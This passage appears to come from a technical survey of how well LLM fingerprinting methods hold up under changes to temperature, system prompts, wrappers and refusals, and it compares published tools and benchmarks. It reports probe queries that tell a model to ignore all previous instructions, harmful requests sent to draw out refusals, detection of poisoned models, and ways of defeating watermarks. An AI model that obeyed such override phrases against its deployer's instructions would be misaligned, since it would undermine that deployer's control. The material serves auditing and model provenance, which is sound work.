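Both remedies also give an unrelated model more chances to match. When the owner picks one reply at random from three candidates, an unrelated model's chance of matching is at most one in three on average. With two replies picked from the same three, the bound rises to two in three. With two picked from ten, it would fall to one in five, and the fingerprinted model's benchmark scores stayed flat with up to ten candidates. The bound is also pessimistic, since most of the unrelated models checked gave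 the planted reply a probability well below 10%.

### Why top-p usually matters less

An owner can also fingerprint a model without changing its weights, by searching for a prompt that makes it give a chosen reply. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SRAF*, did this for Llama-2-7B and put the text they found in the cells of a Markdown table so that it looked less like gibberish. They varied temperature and top-p from 0.1 to 0.9, one at a time. The simpler prompts worked less often above a temperature of 0.7, but the best version still produced the chosen reply more than 90% of the time at 0.9. Top-p had almost no effect on the best version.

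The difference between temperature and top-p follows from how each one works. Suppose the expected reply is the model's most likely token and has probability $p$ once the temperature has acted. With a cut-off of $c$, the tokens that top-p sampling keeps have a total probability of at least $c$, and the software rescales them to add up to 1. The top token always survives, and its new probability $p'$ obeys

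$$p \;\le\; p' \;\le\; \min\left(1,\ \frac{p}{c}\right)$$

A cut-off of 0.9 can raise a reply's probability from 70% to at most 78%, and cannot lower it. Temperature has no such limit. If thirty other replies have a probability of 1% each, doubling the temperature lowers the main reply's probability from 70% to 22%.

This protection covers only replies that are already likely. Top-p can remove unlikely ones. For example, before training, the replies that Nasery and colleagues chose would never have appeared with a cut-off of 0.8. Top-p also removes rare answers, which a method that compares frequencies may be counting.

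Wang and colleagues got their best version by searching for a single prompt that worked on both the original model and a pruned copy with some of its structure removed, and with two chat templates. They didn't vary the temperature during the search. The broader search probably helped by making the reply more likely in general, since the success rate on the original model rose from 78% to 98%. It also made the prompt less specific, raising the average false-positive rate on unrelated models from 0.3% to 3.5%. The rate reached 8% on Qwen2.5-7B.

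### Testing at the wrong temperature

*Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest measurement of how accuracy changes when training and test temperatures differ. The study ran three small open models on 30 combinations of serving software and hardware. It trained classifiers to recognise three components from the models' answers alone: the inference engine (the program that runs the model), the attention backend (the code for one central calculation) and the type of graphics processor (GPU). Guessing would give 25%, 17% and 33% accuracy, respectively. The table gives the average accuracy when the training and test answers were generated at the same temperature and at different temperatures.

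| Component | Tested at | Trained at the same temperature | Trained at another temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine | 0.3 | 80% | 39% (0.6), 38% (0.9) |
| Inference engine | 0.6 | 76% | 48% (0.3), 49% (0.9) |
| Inference engine | 0.9 | 76% | 44% (0.3), 44% (0.6) |
| Attention backend | 0.3 | 71% | 37% (0.6), 38% (0.9) |
| Attention backend | 0.6 | 58% | 37% (0.3), 36% (0.9) |
| Attention backend | 0.9 | 46% | 30% (0.3), 33% (0.6) |
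| GPU type | 0.3 | 78% | 34% (0.6), 34% (0.9) |
| GPU type | 0.6 | 59% | 41% (0.3), 42% (0.9) |
| GPU type | 0.9 | 58% | 40% (0.3), 38% (0.6) |

Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered accuracy in identifying the inference engine by four percentage points, while training the classifier at a different temperature from the one used in testing lowered it by 27 to 42. For answers sampled at 0.3, this mismatch reduced GPU identification from 78% to almost exactly chance. The size of the mismatch hardly mattered, since training at 0.6 was no better than training at 0.9 for these answers. The classifiers learn how often certain answers occur, and temperature also changes those frequencies, probably more than a change of chip does.

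The danger is smaller than these numbers suggest for a test that only has to tell one model from another. All 30 systems ran the same weights, so the signal was small, and a different model usually changes the answers much more. Quantisation or a minor update produces a much fainter signal than a change of model, so a test for either could suffer a similar fall.

Collecting more answers doesn't correct a temperature mismatch, because it only gives a more precise estimate of frequencies at the wrong temperature. In the matched tests, accuracy stopped improving after 10 to 20 answers per prompt, because by then the sampling noise had mostly averaged out.

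Training over many temperatures should help more, but it requires many more answers. The researchers collected 768 training answers per prompt from each system, so even their smallest sufficient set, 113 prompts, would need about 2.6 million answers per temperature. To avoid training at many temperatures, Wimbauer and colleagues suggest repeating one prompt, estimating the provider's temperature from how much the answers vary, and training at that setting. However, their tester already knows which model is running, unlike a customer who suspects a substitution.

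### Randomness at temperature zero

At temperature zero the software should always take the highest-scoring token, which would remove both the sampling noise and the mismatch. Wimbauer and colleagues identified every component with 100% accuracy at that setting. So the same weights give reliably different answers on different systems, even without sampling.

In one yes-or-no prompt, for example, they asked Qwen2.5-7B whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. "No" had a probability of 62% on one system, the two answers tied at 50% on another, and "Yes" had 56% on a third. At temperature zero, the first system therefore answers "No" and the third "Yes". A tester who took the reference from the first system and then queried the third could report that the model had changed, when only the serving software and the chip had.

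Working backwards gives "No" a lead of 0.5 in score on the first system and "Yes" a lead of 0.25 on the third. One would expect such round gaps from BF16, the 16-bit number format the models used. Between 16 and 32, for example, BF16 can represent only multiples of 0.125, so a tiny difference in the arithmetic can move a score in that range by 0.125.

A single machine can give different answers to the same prompt at temperature zero. Rounding, the usual explanation, is only part of the reason. A processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the order of addition affects the rounding. For example, computing $0.1 + 10^{20} - 10^{20}$ from left to right gives 0, but starting with the two large numbers gives 0.1. However, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same GPU gave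 results that were identical to the last bit.

The batch size varies with the load, and the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. The software developer Simon Willison highlighted the company's point that services running on ordinary processors or Google's TPU chips have the same problem as those running on GPUs.

In the company's main test, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature zero produced 80 different completions. After the company rewrote the operations so that batch size no longer affected the order of addition, all 1,000 completions were identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that this change increased the time for a benchmark from 26 seconds to 42. Only the provider can make the change, and it has little reason to slow its service to help an auditor.

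Load usually varies with the time of day, so a tester who collects the reference at night and checks the endpoint at noon compares small batches with large ones. The difference could look like a silent update. Wimbauer and colleagues trained their classifiers on batches of 32, 64 and 128 requests and tested them on batches of 256, all at temperature zero. Accuracy fell from 100% to between 68% and 99%, depending on the model and the component.

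A tester can reduce the problem by alternating between collecting reference answers and test answers, or by spreading both over the whole day. Short answers also help. Chauvin and colleagues instead use border inputs to exploit the remaining variation.

### Models that reason before answering

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and many services hide this text. The first visible token is then not the first token that the model generated. If $x$ is the prompt, $a$ the visible answer and $r$ the hidden reasoning, the tester samples from

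$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\,P(a \mid x, r)$$

In reasoning models, the temperature affects every hidden reasoning token as well as the answer. Lowering it therefore both sharpens the distribution of answers and changes which lines of reasoning occur. Some services fix the temperature for these models, so the tester can't lower it to reduce the noise.

Single-token fingerprints depend on the model answering immediately, without reasoning first. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers, such as a random number or a favourite colour, in four languages. He compared how often each answer occurred and reached an error rate of 7.3% at the threshold where false alarms and misses are equally frequent. He switched reasoning off wherever he could and excluded the endpoints where he couldn't. OpenAI's o-series rejects requests to turn reasoning off, and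 other endpoints reasoned anyway and used up the 16-token limit. He also excluded some flagship chat models that used 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing any reasoning.

Raising the token limit would make some of these endpoints usable again, but at a higher cost. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) notes that most major providers charge for hidden reasoning, and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. Bruckner's short audit takes about 120 requests. At an assumed price of $10 per million output tokens, it would cost 6 cents with 50 hidden tokens per answer and about $3 with 2,624. A customer could easily afford one audit at the higher figure, but hourly audits would cost about $27,600 a year. A one-word question should usually need much less reasoning than that. The extra reasoning also produces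 a different fingerprint, which depends on how long the provider lets the model reason, and this is a harder problem than the cost.

### Telling a temperature shift from changed weights

The methods above either tolerate temperature or try to match it. *RESF* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) treats a temperature shift as innocent and tests for changes that such a shift can't explain. The test is meant for a model owner who uploads a model to a cloud provider and wants to know whether anyone has altered it. The owner needs the weights to create the prompts, but only black-box access for the later checks.

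The owner searches for prompts $x$ that maximise

$$J(x) = \big\lVert \nabla_\theta H(x;\theta_0) \big\rVert_2 - \lambda\, H(x;\theta_0)$$

$H$ is the entropy of the next token, which is low when one token dominates, and $\theta_0$ stands for the original weights. The first term is large when a small change in the weights would strongly affect the entropy. The second, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises prompts whose answers already vary. These prompts have one clearly most likely token that a small change in the weights can displace, unlike border inputs, which are chosen so that their top tokens are tied.

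For each prompt, the owner records every next token with a probability above 1% at a temperature of 0.7. The tester then sends the prompt up to 100 times and applies two rules.

Rule E reacts to tokens outside the recorded list. If the unrecorded tokens have a total probability of $p_{\text{out}}$, the rule reports tampering when one of them turns up within the first

$$N_E = \left\lceil \frac{\log(1-\alpha_E)}{\log(1-p_{\text{out}})} \right\rceil$$

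answers, where $\alpha_E$ is the accepted false-alarm rate. With $\alpha_E$ at 1% and $p_{\text{out}}$ at 0.1%, the limit is 11 answers. A stray token in the fiftieth answer doesn't count.

Rule P checks the proportions of the recorded tokens. If their recorded probabilities are $p_i$, a change of temperature alone can produce only distributions of the form

$$q_i(\beta) = \frac{p_i^{\beta}}{\sum_j p_j^{\beta}}$$

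From the thirtieth answer on, the rule finds the $\beta$ that fits best and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the remaining difference is too large to be due to chance. Suppose the recorded probabilities are 60% "Yes", 30% "Sure" and 10% "No". Halving the temperature gives roughly 78%, 20% and 2%, which the rule accepts. It rejects 78%, 2% and 20%, because no temperature can swap the order of "Sure" and "No". The rule needs at least three tokens to be useful, because with only two it usually can't distinguish a new temperature from new weights. It also fits $\beta$ separately for each prompt, so it doesn't check whether one temperature fits all the prompts.

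Hu and colleagues tried to detect when five open models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters had been fine-tuned, trained on poisoned data, quantised or replaced by another model. Using a single prompt, they detected between 32% and 93% of the changes, with false-positive rates of 0.2% to 1.5%. Light fine-tuning was the hardest to detect. With five prompts, the detection rate rose to between 96% and 100%, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.5% or less.

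The five-prompt results are hard to reconcile with the published algorithm, which handles one prompt at a time. For light fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-0.5B, one prompt detected 38% of cases with 1.5% false positives. Flagging a change whenever at least one of five independent prompts detected it would catch about 91% of cases with 7% false positives, but the paper reports 99% and 0.5%. Requiring detections from more than one prompt would catch fewer cases, so the researchers must have pooled the evidence in a way the paper doesn't explain.

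The method works well across temperatures, but raising the temperature increases false positives and lowering it makes tampering harder to detect. On an unaltered model, the false-positive rate was 0.03% at a temperature of 0.1, 1.53% at the recorded 0.7 and 2.12% at 1.0. Rule E assumes that a temperature change can't introduce new tokens, which is only roughly true. A token with a probability of 0.5% at 0.7 is too rare for the list, but its probability can reach about 2.4% at 1.0. At lower temperatures, the most likely token is sampled more often and the others appear less, but five prompts were still enough to detect about 85% of the altered models at 0.1. Lowering top-p from 0.99 to 0.7 changed the single-prompt detection rate by only a few percentage points.

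All this takes more work than repeating an ordinary question. Making 100 prompts for a 7-billion-parameter model took about eight hours on two GPUs, and a check with five prompts can take 500 requests. The prompts also stand out from natural text. Their perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict, averaged 5,729, against 22 for natural text of the same length. Spreading the pieces of a prompt through ordinary text lowered the perplexity to 32, and Hu and colleagues report that the resulting prompts remained robust.

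### From open models to unknown settings

All these sweeps used open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, and Wang and colleagues list commercial services as untested. The direction of the effects should carry over to any service that samples from a softmax, because temperature changes the probabilities in the same way. A fingerprint that fails at a temperature of 0.9 on an open model is therefore not trustworthy on a service that could be using the same temperature. The exact rates are much less likely to carry over, since they depend on the probability each model assigns to the expected reply.

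Surviving a sweep is weaker evidence than failing one, because the sweeps usually changed one setting and held the rest fixed, while a real service may differ from the reference in temperature, top-p, repetition penalty and system prompt all at once. RESF, for example, allows only for differences in temperature. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, which can change their order, and Rule P would then flag an honest provider for tampering.

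A sweep also can't measure the false-positive rate across a whole market. RESF's 2.12% is the rate for one unaltered model served at temperature 1.0. The rate across honest providers depends on how many of them use each combination of settings, which can only be learned from data from the services.

A tester can collect references over the whole plausible range of settings if the model is open, but only for the settings that the developer's own service allows if it is closed.

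## Experiments with system prompts and application wrappers

A system prompt can disturb a fingerprint more than a change of temperature can. Temperature only rescales the model's token scores, whereas a system prompt is part of the text from which the model computes them and can raise or lower any of them. If $s$ is the system prompt and $x$ the tester's message, the probability of a reply $y$ with $L$ tokens is

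$$P(y \mid s, x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} P(y_t \mid s, x, y_{<t})$$

The probability of every token in the reply depends on the system prompt, so the prompt affects the whole reply. A rule that every answer must begin with "ANSWER:" shifts all the other tokens to later positions, and a persona changes which words the model uses. A tester can't correct for a system prompt the way RESF corrects for temperature, because no single number describes its effect.

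In an example from their LLMmap paper, Pasquini and colleagues told Llama-3.1-8B to act as a fitness tracker assistant and asked for the size of its training dataset. It answered that, as a fitness tracker assistant, it had learned from user interactions and physical activity data. A copy of the model trained to stop refusing harmful requests gave almost the same answer under the same prompt. The persona changed what both models said but left them recognisably alike, and a fingerprint that works despite system prompts depends on such similarities.

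Application wrappers have similar effects. A wrapper is software that puts the user's message into a larger template, for instance with retrieved documents or an instruction to reason step by step.

### Asking a model its name

Even without a system prompt, few models can identify themselves correctly. Pasquini and colleagues found that most of those that could gave only a family name, such as Phi. Only one model they tested, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1, gave its exact version. Two of Cohere's Aya models identified themselves as Coral, another Cohere model. Further training can also change the answer. A version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on medical data named OpenAI as its developer.

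A model's wrong answer about its identity can still help to distinguish it from other models. Phi-3-mini called itself GPT-4, while the Phi-3-medium models called themselves Phi. Google's Gemma models declined to answer in a phrase that no other model used.

Pasquini and colleagues put an instruction to ignore all previous instructions before the question, to stop a name in the system prompt from overriding the answer. In their example, this raised identification accuracy by 4%, with the largest gain on questions about the model's name. Developers have since trained models to give the system prompt priority over such instructions, so this probably works less well on newer models.

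### LLMmap

LLMmap was the first active tool for recognising a model inside an application whose configuration the tester doesn't know. Pasquini and colleagues started with about 50 candidate queries and repeatedly added the one that improved accuracy most, until they had eight. Two ask for the size and cut-off date of the training data. Three ask who created the model, which model it is and whether 9/11 was real, and each also tells the model to ignore what came before. The rest are a true-or-false question about climate change, a greeting that mixes French, English and Spanish, and a harmful request meant to draw a refusal.

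An existing language model converts each query and its reply into lists of numbers. A small neural network with about 8 million parameters then combines the eight results and identifies the model that wrote the replies. The network has to learn which features of the replies stay the same when the configuration changes, so its training data must contain many configurations.

The researchers simulated applications built on 42 model versions, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each application had its own temperature and frequency penalty and used one of 60 system prompts. The published examples are ordinary business instructions, such as those for a bank's financial adviser or a library assistant. One application in five also had a wrapper. Some wrappers placed four to six random passages from a question-answering dataset around the query, as a retrieval system might, and others asked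 for step-by-step reasoning.

The researchers trained the network on half of the sampling settings, system prompts and wrapper templates, and tested it on the other half. Only temperature zero appeared in both halves, so the network couldn't succeed by memorising how GPT-4o behaves as a library assistant.

They tested the tool in three ways:

- With all 42 models in the training data, the network named the right one 95.3% of the time. Three queries were enough for 90%, and accuracy levelled off after eight.
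- In the open-set version, the network produces a signature for each model, and the tester looks for the closest one in a database. This was right 91% of the time and lets testers add models without retraining the network.
- To imitate the arrival of a new model, the researchers left one model out of training and added only its signature to the database. They repeated this for all 42 and averaged 81.2%. Ten further models that had played no part in the tool's design gave 81.7%.

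The last figure matters most to customers today, because new models appear far more often than anyone retrains a classifier. An error rate of nearly one in five is too high to justify an accusation based on a single run.

The published averages don't separate applications with wrappers from those without. However, wrappers were present in only about 20% of the tests, so even perfect accuracy in the other 80% would leave some correct answers to account for. Accuracy with a wrapper must have been at least about

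$$\frac{0.953 - 0.80}{0.20} \approx 77\%$$

The true figure is probably higher, since the tool also made mistakes without wrappers. The averages don't measure how much a system prompt reduces accuracy, because there is no separate result for models without one.

The tool was least accurate at distinguishing closely related models. It identified Llama-3-70B-Instruct correctly only about 85% of the time, mostly because it misclassified it as Smaug, a version fine-tuned by another company. A customer who suspects a reseller of substituting a closely related model therefore needs more evidence than one who suspects an unrelated model.

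### LeaFBench

Shao and colleagues' benchmark, LeaFBench, makes the effect of each change easier to see. It contains 149 model instances from seven families and covers 13 kinds of modification, including fine-tuning, quantisation, three types of system prompt and retrieval. The task is to decide whether a suspect model descends from a given source. The 13 possible sources are seven instruction-tuned models (trained to follow requests) and the six pre-trained models behind them.

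The comparison covered four black-box methods. Two of them, LLMmap and the MMD test of Gao and colleagues, were mentioned above. The third is a simple baseline that averages numerical representations of the replies. The fourth, TRAP, searches for a string of text that makes one particular model answer with a chosen number.

Each cell in the table below gives the area under the ROC curve (AUC), followed by the partial AUC, which covers only false-positive rates up to 5%. The first column of results is for instruction-tuned models without an added prompt.

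| Method | No added prompt | General prompt | Persona | Step-by-step reasoning | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | 0.682 / 0.763 | 0.650 / 0.657 | 0.677 / 0.738 | 0.680 / 0.725 | 0.696 / 0.618 |
| MMD test | 0.725 / 0.763 | 0.659 / 0.707 | 0.719 / 0.763 | 0.721 / 0.763 | 0.699 / 0.696 |
| Averaged replies | 0.631 / 0.763 | 0.585 / 0.661 | 0.631 / 0.763 | 0.632 / 0.762 | 0.568 / 0.570 |
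| TRAP | 0.757 / 0.701 | 0.728 / 0.674 | 0.762 / 0.699 | 0.750 / 0.698 | 0.697 / 0.595 |

These scores look very poor next to LLMmap's 95.3%, but system prompts are not the main reason, since the scores are almost as low without them. A more likely reason is how correct matches are counted. An instruction-tuned model counts as a descendant of both its tuned source and its pre-trained source, so the seven unmodified models have 13 correct matches, seven with tuned sources and six with pre-trained ones. Under the usual scaling of the partial AUC, a method that finds all seven tuned sources and none of the pre-trained ones scores exactly 0.763, the value that recurs in the results. Three of the four methods therefore probably found every tuned source, which is the only ability that matters to a reseller's customer, and missed every pre-trained one.

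By the same reasoning, the persona prompts did not harm the MMD test at low false-positive rates. This is surprising because the test compares replies token by token, but the result rests on very few prompts, since LeaFBench has only six system prompts, two of each type. One persona is Elon Musk, and one general prompt describes a helpful assistant that is "completely uncensored". The general prompts harmed every method more than the personas did, and it isn't clear why.

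Retrieval weakened the fingerprints most, although the ordinary AUC only partly shows this. LLMmap's AUC even rose slightly when retrieval was added. But its average detection rate at false-positive rates from 0 to 5%, calculated from the partial AUC, fell from 54% to 26%. TRAP's rate fell from 42% to 21%, and the MMD test's fell least, from 54% to 41%. The partial AUC is the more useful score because a tester who wants to avoid false accusations has to work at these low false-positive rates.

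### Fingerprints that expect one reply

A single sentence in the system prompt can make a planted fingerprint fail. *Hey, That's My Model! Introducing Chain & Hash, an LLM Fingerprinting Technique* (Russinovich, Cai and Salem, 2024) tested this with seven system prompts. Some were mild, such as a request for courteous answers. Others told the model to talk like a pirate, to begin each answer with "ANSWER:" or to refuse every question that wasn't about the weather.

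They first tried the scalable fingerprints of Nasery and colleagues on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Every planted reply appeared under an ordinary "helpful assistant" prompt, but fewer than 10% appeared under style instructions such as the pirate prompt. An older scheme, Instructional Fingerprinting, was more fragile. The request for courteous answers by itself pushed the probability of its planted reply below 4%.

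Nasery and colleagues' software can plant the fingerprints inside the model's normal chat format. With this option, about 90% of the fingerprint replies survived the style instructions, but the model no longer followed system prompts reliably in ordinary conversations. The training had apparently weakened the effect of system prompts in general, which would make the model a worse product.

Chain & Hash tries to teach the model to ignore the system prompt only when it receives a fingerprint question. The owner writes ten questions and a list of 256 short replies, such as "Sure". For each question, a cryptographic hash of that question, all the other questions and the reply list determines the reply. This prevents someone from claiming another company's model by choosing questions and replies that fit its existing behaviour. The owner then trains the model to give each question its assigned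 reply under many different system prompts. The training data also includes ordinary questions with the model's original answers, so that its other behaviour stays the same.

Without the varied system prompts in training, the pirate and weather prompts defeated the fingerprint on every model tested. After training with varied system prompts, fingerprint questions made of random tokens kept a strength of over 99% under all seven prompts, while the strength of natural-language questions averaged 82.8%. Random questions are probably easier for the model to distinguish from ordinary questions, but they are also easier for a thief to filter out.

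The owner claims a match when at least two of the ten replies are correct. If an unrelated model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving each expected reply, the false-positive rate is about 1 in 22,000. The rule tolerates up to eight wrong replies, but the style instructions caused a higher failure rate than that in the earlier scheme. If each question had a 10% chance of success, the owner would detect a match only 26% of the time.

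### Searching for a prompt that survives other prompts

System prompts also weaken SRAF, Wang and colleagues' method of searching for a prompt that makes an unmodified model give a chosen reply. They tested it under nine system prompts, including ones for a tax adviser and a marketing assistant. Fingerprints found by searching on Llama-2-7B alone worked only 18% of the time under the tax adviser prompt.

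Their broader search covers several models $M_i$ and chat templates $t_j$ at once. Writing $p$ for the question, $u$ for the text that the search adjusts and $y^*$ for the chosen reply, the search maximises

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \log P\big(y^* \mid p, u;\, M_i, t_j\big)$$

The logarithm matters because a very low probability in any one setting sharply lowers the average. Suppose one text draws the reply with a probability of 90% under the first template and 1% under the second, while another text reaches 40% under both. The first text has the higher average probability, but the second has the higher average logarithm and is the better choice for a tester who doesn't know the template.

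| Search covers | No added prompt | Mean over nine prompts | Worst to best prompt | Average false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model, one template | 78% | 26% | 18–48% | 0.3% |
| Plus a related model | 83% | 35% | 22–56% | 0.8% |
| Plus other templates | 90% | 48% | 26–72% | 1.1% |
| Plus a pruned copy and a second template | 98% | 86% | 72–96% | 3.5% |

The middle two rows average several versions of the search. Templates helped more than related models did, but neither was enough alone. The nine system prompts in the test were different from the templates in the search, so the improvement carried over to new prompts.

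The higher false-positive rate in the last row matters less if the tester sends many fingerprint prompts and counts the successes. In the simplest version, the genuine model's worst result was 18% and the highest result for an unrelated model was 2%. In the best version, these figures were 72% and 8%, which leaves much more room to set a threshold between them. But Wang and colleagues measured the false positives without the nine system prompts, and they don't claim the method works with every template a deployer might write.

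### A signal spread over many replies

In *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks*, Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025) train the model to favour certain words whenever it handles one type of text, French in their main experiments, so the fingerprint does not depend on any particular reply. At each step, a secret key and the preceding tokens divide the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the trained model chooses green ones slightly more often than usual. The training keeps the model close to its original behaviour on other text.

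To check a suspect service, the owner sends French questions, joins the replies together and counts the green tokens. If a share $\gamma$ of tokens would be green by chance, and a share $\hat\gamma$ of $n$ tokens is green, the test statistic is roughly

$$z = \frac{\hat\gamma - \gamma}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)/n}}$$

The full version also corrects for repeated text. Suppose half the tokens would be green by chance, and a system prompt has weakened the signal until only 50.5% are. A single reply of 200 tokens gives an expected $z$ of 0.14, which is too low to detect the signal. A thousand such replies together give about 4.5, which would occur by chance only about four times in a million. An owner who can make enough queries can therefore still detect a signal that a system prompt has weakened considerably.

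Gloaguen and colleagues used 1,000 queries, costing about $0.20, and repeated each test five times on three models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their three realistic system prompts told the model to acknowledge the question, reason first or mention the company deploying it. They detected the watermark in all 45 tests. Under these prompts, they never detected Nasery and colleagues' scheme on the two larger models, even though the owner could check up to 1,024 planted pairs. Asking more questions didn't help, probably because a system prompt that suppresses one planted reply tends to suppress the others too.

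Instructional Fingerprinting did much better in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments than in Russinovich and colleagues', and succeeded every time in seven of the nine combinations of model and prompt. The two studies used different system prompts and criteria for success. Gloaguen and colleagues counted a detection when any of eight queries produced the planted reply, while Russinovich and colleagues measured the reply's probability. Results for the same scheme are therefore hard to compare across papers.

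The researchers also tried to defeat the watermark with a system prompt that told the model to reply in English. The replies were mostly in English, but the French questions still triggered a weaker version of the signal, and the test detected it every time. A deployer who knew that French was the trigger could block French questions, but would lose French-speaking customers. The watermark also lowered scores on a French benchmark by one to three percentage points.

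### When the system prompt should change the fingerprint

The methods above are all meant to identify a model whatever its system prompt. In *FLIPS*, Richardeau, Dashyan and colleagues (2026) argue that regulators need fingerprints that also detect changes to the prompt. Regulators test how a service behaves, and the same weights can be safe under one system prompt and harmful under another. If the fingerprint is unaffected by the prompt, a provider could pass a safety audit, change the prompt and still appear to run the approved system. Richardeau and colleagues therefore want to identify the instance, meaning the exact weights together with the system prompt and sampling settings.

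FLIPS asks a model to write a random sequence made up of two words or symbols, such as "car" and "sun". Models do this badly. In most positions, one option was at least twice as probable as the other, so the model's biases largely determined the sequence. These biases depend on the whole configuration. FLIPS computes 57 statistics for each sequence, 31 of them from a standard set of tests for random number generators, and a classifier matches them to a known instance.

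The benchmark has 237 instances of 25 open models, with four system prompts, four temperatures and some quantised or uncensored versions. FLIPS identified the exact instance 60% of the time with eight queries and 77% with 32. LLMmap, retrained for this task, reached at most 33%. A tool that always identified the underlying model but guessed the configuration at random would score 25/237, or about 11%, so even LLMmap's queries reveal something about the configuration. They reveal much less than FLIPS's random sequences do, as expected, because they were chosen to be insensitive to configuration.

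FLIPS recognised instances with a system prompt that encourages harmful answers 86% of the time, but those with conservative and liberal personas only 57% and 55% of the time. Such personas can strongly change a model's opinions, yet they apparently have less effect on how it writes random sequences. This points to a weakness in the regulatory argument, because a system prompt could change the behaviour a regulator cares about without much changing the sequences that FLIPS measures.

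Recognising a configuration that is missing from the database is harder still. When 10% of the instances were new, FLIPS flagged 41% of the tests on them, and only 23% of its flags were correct. These figures imply that it also wrongly flagged about 15% of tests on known instances. Most new instances differed from a known one in only one respect, such as the system prompt. A regulator would face this case if a provider quietly edited an approved prompt, so FLIPS is more useful for confirming a registered configuration than for catching an unregistered one. Richardeau and colleagues compare it to a licence plate, which helps identify honest drivers but can be forged by a criminal.

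White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, try to identify a chatbot's base model and to detect when two chatbots share a system prompt, so that investigators can trace chatbots that run scams. The base model would show which company's technology the scammers use, and a shared system prompt would suggest that the same group runs both chatbots.

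White and colleagues' classifiers identified the base model with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation, without knowing the system prompt. Recognising a particular system prompt was also possible, but it required a large amount of new training data for each prompt, and scammers can write as many prompts as they like. The team therefore trained a second model to judge from two chatbots' conversations whether their prompts were the same. On prompts absent from its training data, this model reached an AUC of 0.768 with one conversation from each chatbot and 0.943 with 50.

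That improvement would be larger if the errors were only random. Under a simple model with normally distributed scores and independent errors, 50 conversations would raise an AUC of 0.768 almost to 1. Some pairs of different prompts probably produce similar conversations no matter how many conversations an investigator collects. Scammers who sell the same product would probably write such prompts, so a match justifies further investigation but is weak evidence of a shared operator by itself.

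### Choosing a method for the purpose

For a reseller's customer, the main danger is that an honest provider has added its own system prompt. A prompt that makes every answer begin with a friendly phrase would change the text that follows, much as the missing space did on Hugging Face's service, and the MMD test could flag the genuine model. *AgentProv* avoids this problem by comparing the model's choices of tools, because a rule about tone is unlikely to affect whether the model picks a web search or a calculator.

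Suppose the genuine model picks search, calculator and calendar 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A system prompt that sets a friendly tone might change this to 58%, 31% and 11%, while a cheaper model picks them 40%, 35% and 25% of the time. The squared distances from the genuine model's frequencies are 0.0006 and 0.065, so a threshold between them would pass the honest provider and flag the substitute. The approach fails if the hidden prompt contains rules about tools, such as an instruction to search whenever possible. It also requires an endpoint that lets customers define tools.

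Where tools aren't available, the best option is probably a classifier like LLMmap, trained on many system prompts and wrappers. The customer should treat its result as grounds for a closer look, especially if the suspected substitute is a close relative. FLIPS alone would suit this customer badly, because it classifies the same model as a different instance when the provider adds a harmless prompt.

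A model owner has more options before release than after it. The watermark has the best results under changed system prompts, and the 1,000 queries it needs are a small number for a dispute over a stolen model. Chain & Hash needs far fewer queries and is a reasonable choice if the suspect service limits them. For a model already released, the remaining option is to search over several templates and related models, although the evidence for system prompts comes from Llama-2-7B, which is small and old by current standards.

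Regulators, and companies that depend on stable behaviour, need a test that reacts to the system prompt, but they also need to know whether the weights have changed. FLIPS already identifies the underlying model first, rarely making a mistake, and then the configuration. Reporting the two results separately would let a regulator distinguish a new prompt on an approved model from a new model. The regulator would have to retest the service's behaviour in either case, because the fingerprint can't show whether the new prompt is harmless.

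## Experiments with refusals and safety filters

A system prompt changes how a model answers a probe, but a refusal can leave the tester without an answer. The response the tester gets instead depends on which part of the service declined the request.

| What happened | What the tester receives | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| The model refused | The model's own wording | Often a good deal about the model |
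| A separate filter replaced the answer | A stock phrase or an empty reply | Something about the service, nothing about the model |
| A safety rule sent the request to another model | An ordinary answer from that model | A true fingerprint of the wrong model |

Suppose that for one prompt a filter blocks a share $b$ of the answers, and a safety rule sends a share $r$ of the requests to another model $M'$. The tester then samples from

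$$P_{\text{endpoint}} = (1-b-r)\,P_M + b\,\delta_{\text{stock}} + r\,P_{M'}$$

where $P_M$ is the named model's own distribution, including its refusals, and $\delta_{\text{stock}}$ stands for the stock phrase. Only the first term is evidence about the named model. For most harmless prompts $b$ and $r$ should be close to zero, but for a sensitive prompt one of them can be close to 1. Collecting more answers to such a prompt doesn't help.

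### Refusal wording as evidence

Pasquini and colleagues use harmful requests to identify models, much as network engineers identify a computer's operating system by sending it a malformed packet and studying the error message. Models differ in how they refuse. For example, Mixtral-8x7B tended to restate the harmful task in its reply, while GPT-4o did not. The wording of refusals should survive most system prompts, because safety training usually takes priority over a deployer's instructions. Harmful requests can also distinguish an ordinary model from a copy trained not to refuse.

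Harmful requests and questions about the model's identity were the most effective kinds of query that Pasquini and colleagues tried. Telling the model to ignore previous instructions made the identity questions more effective but made little difference to the harmful requests. This fits the idea that system prompts have little effect on refusals.

Models also differ in where a refusal begins. Chae, Jin and Kim (2025) found in *From Threat to Tool* that words typical of a refusal usually become likely at the first or second token in Qwen2.5-7B, around the third in Llama-3.1-8B, and later in Mistral-7B. The wording differed enough that the researchers compiled a separate list of refusal words for each model. A black-box tester can't see the token probabilities behind the timing result, but can compare the wording and count how often each model refuses.

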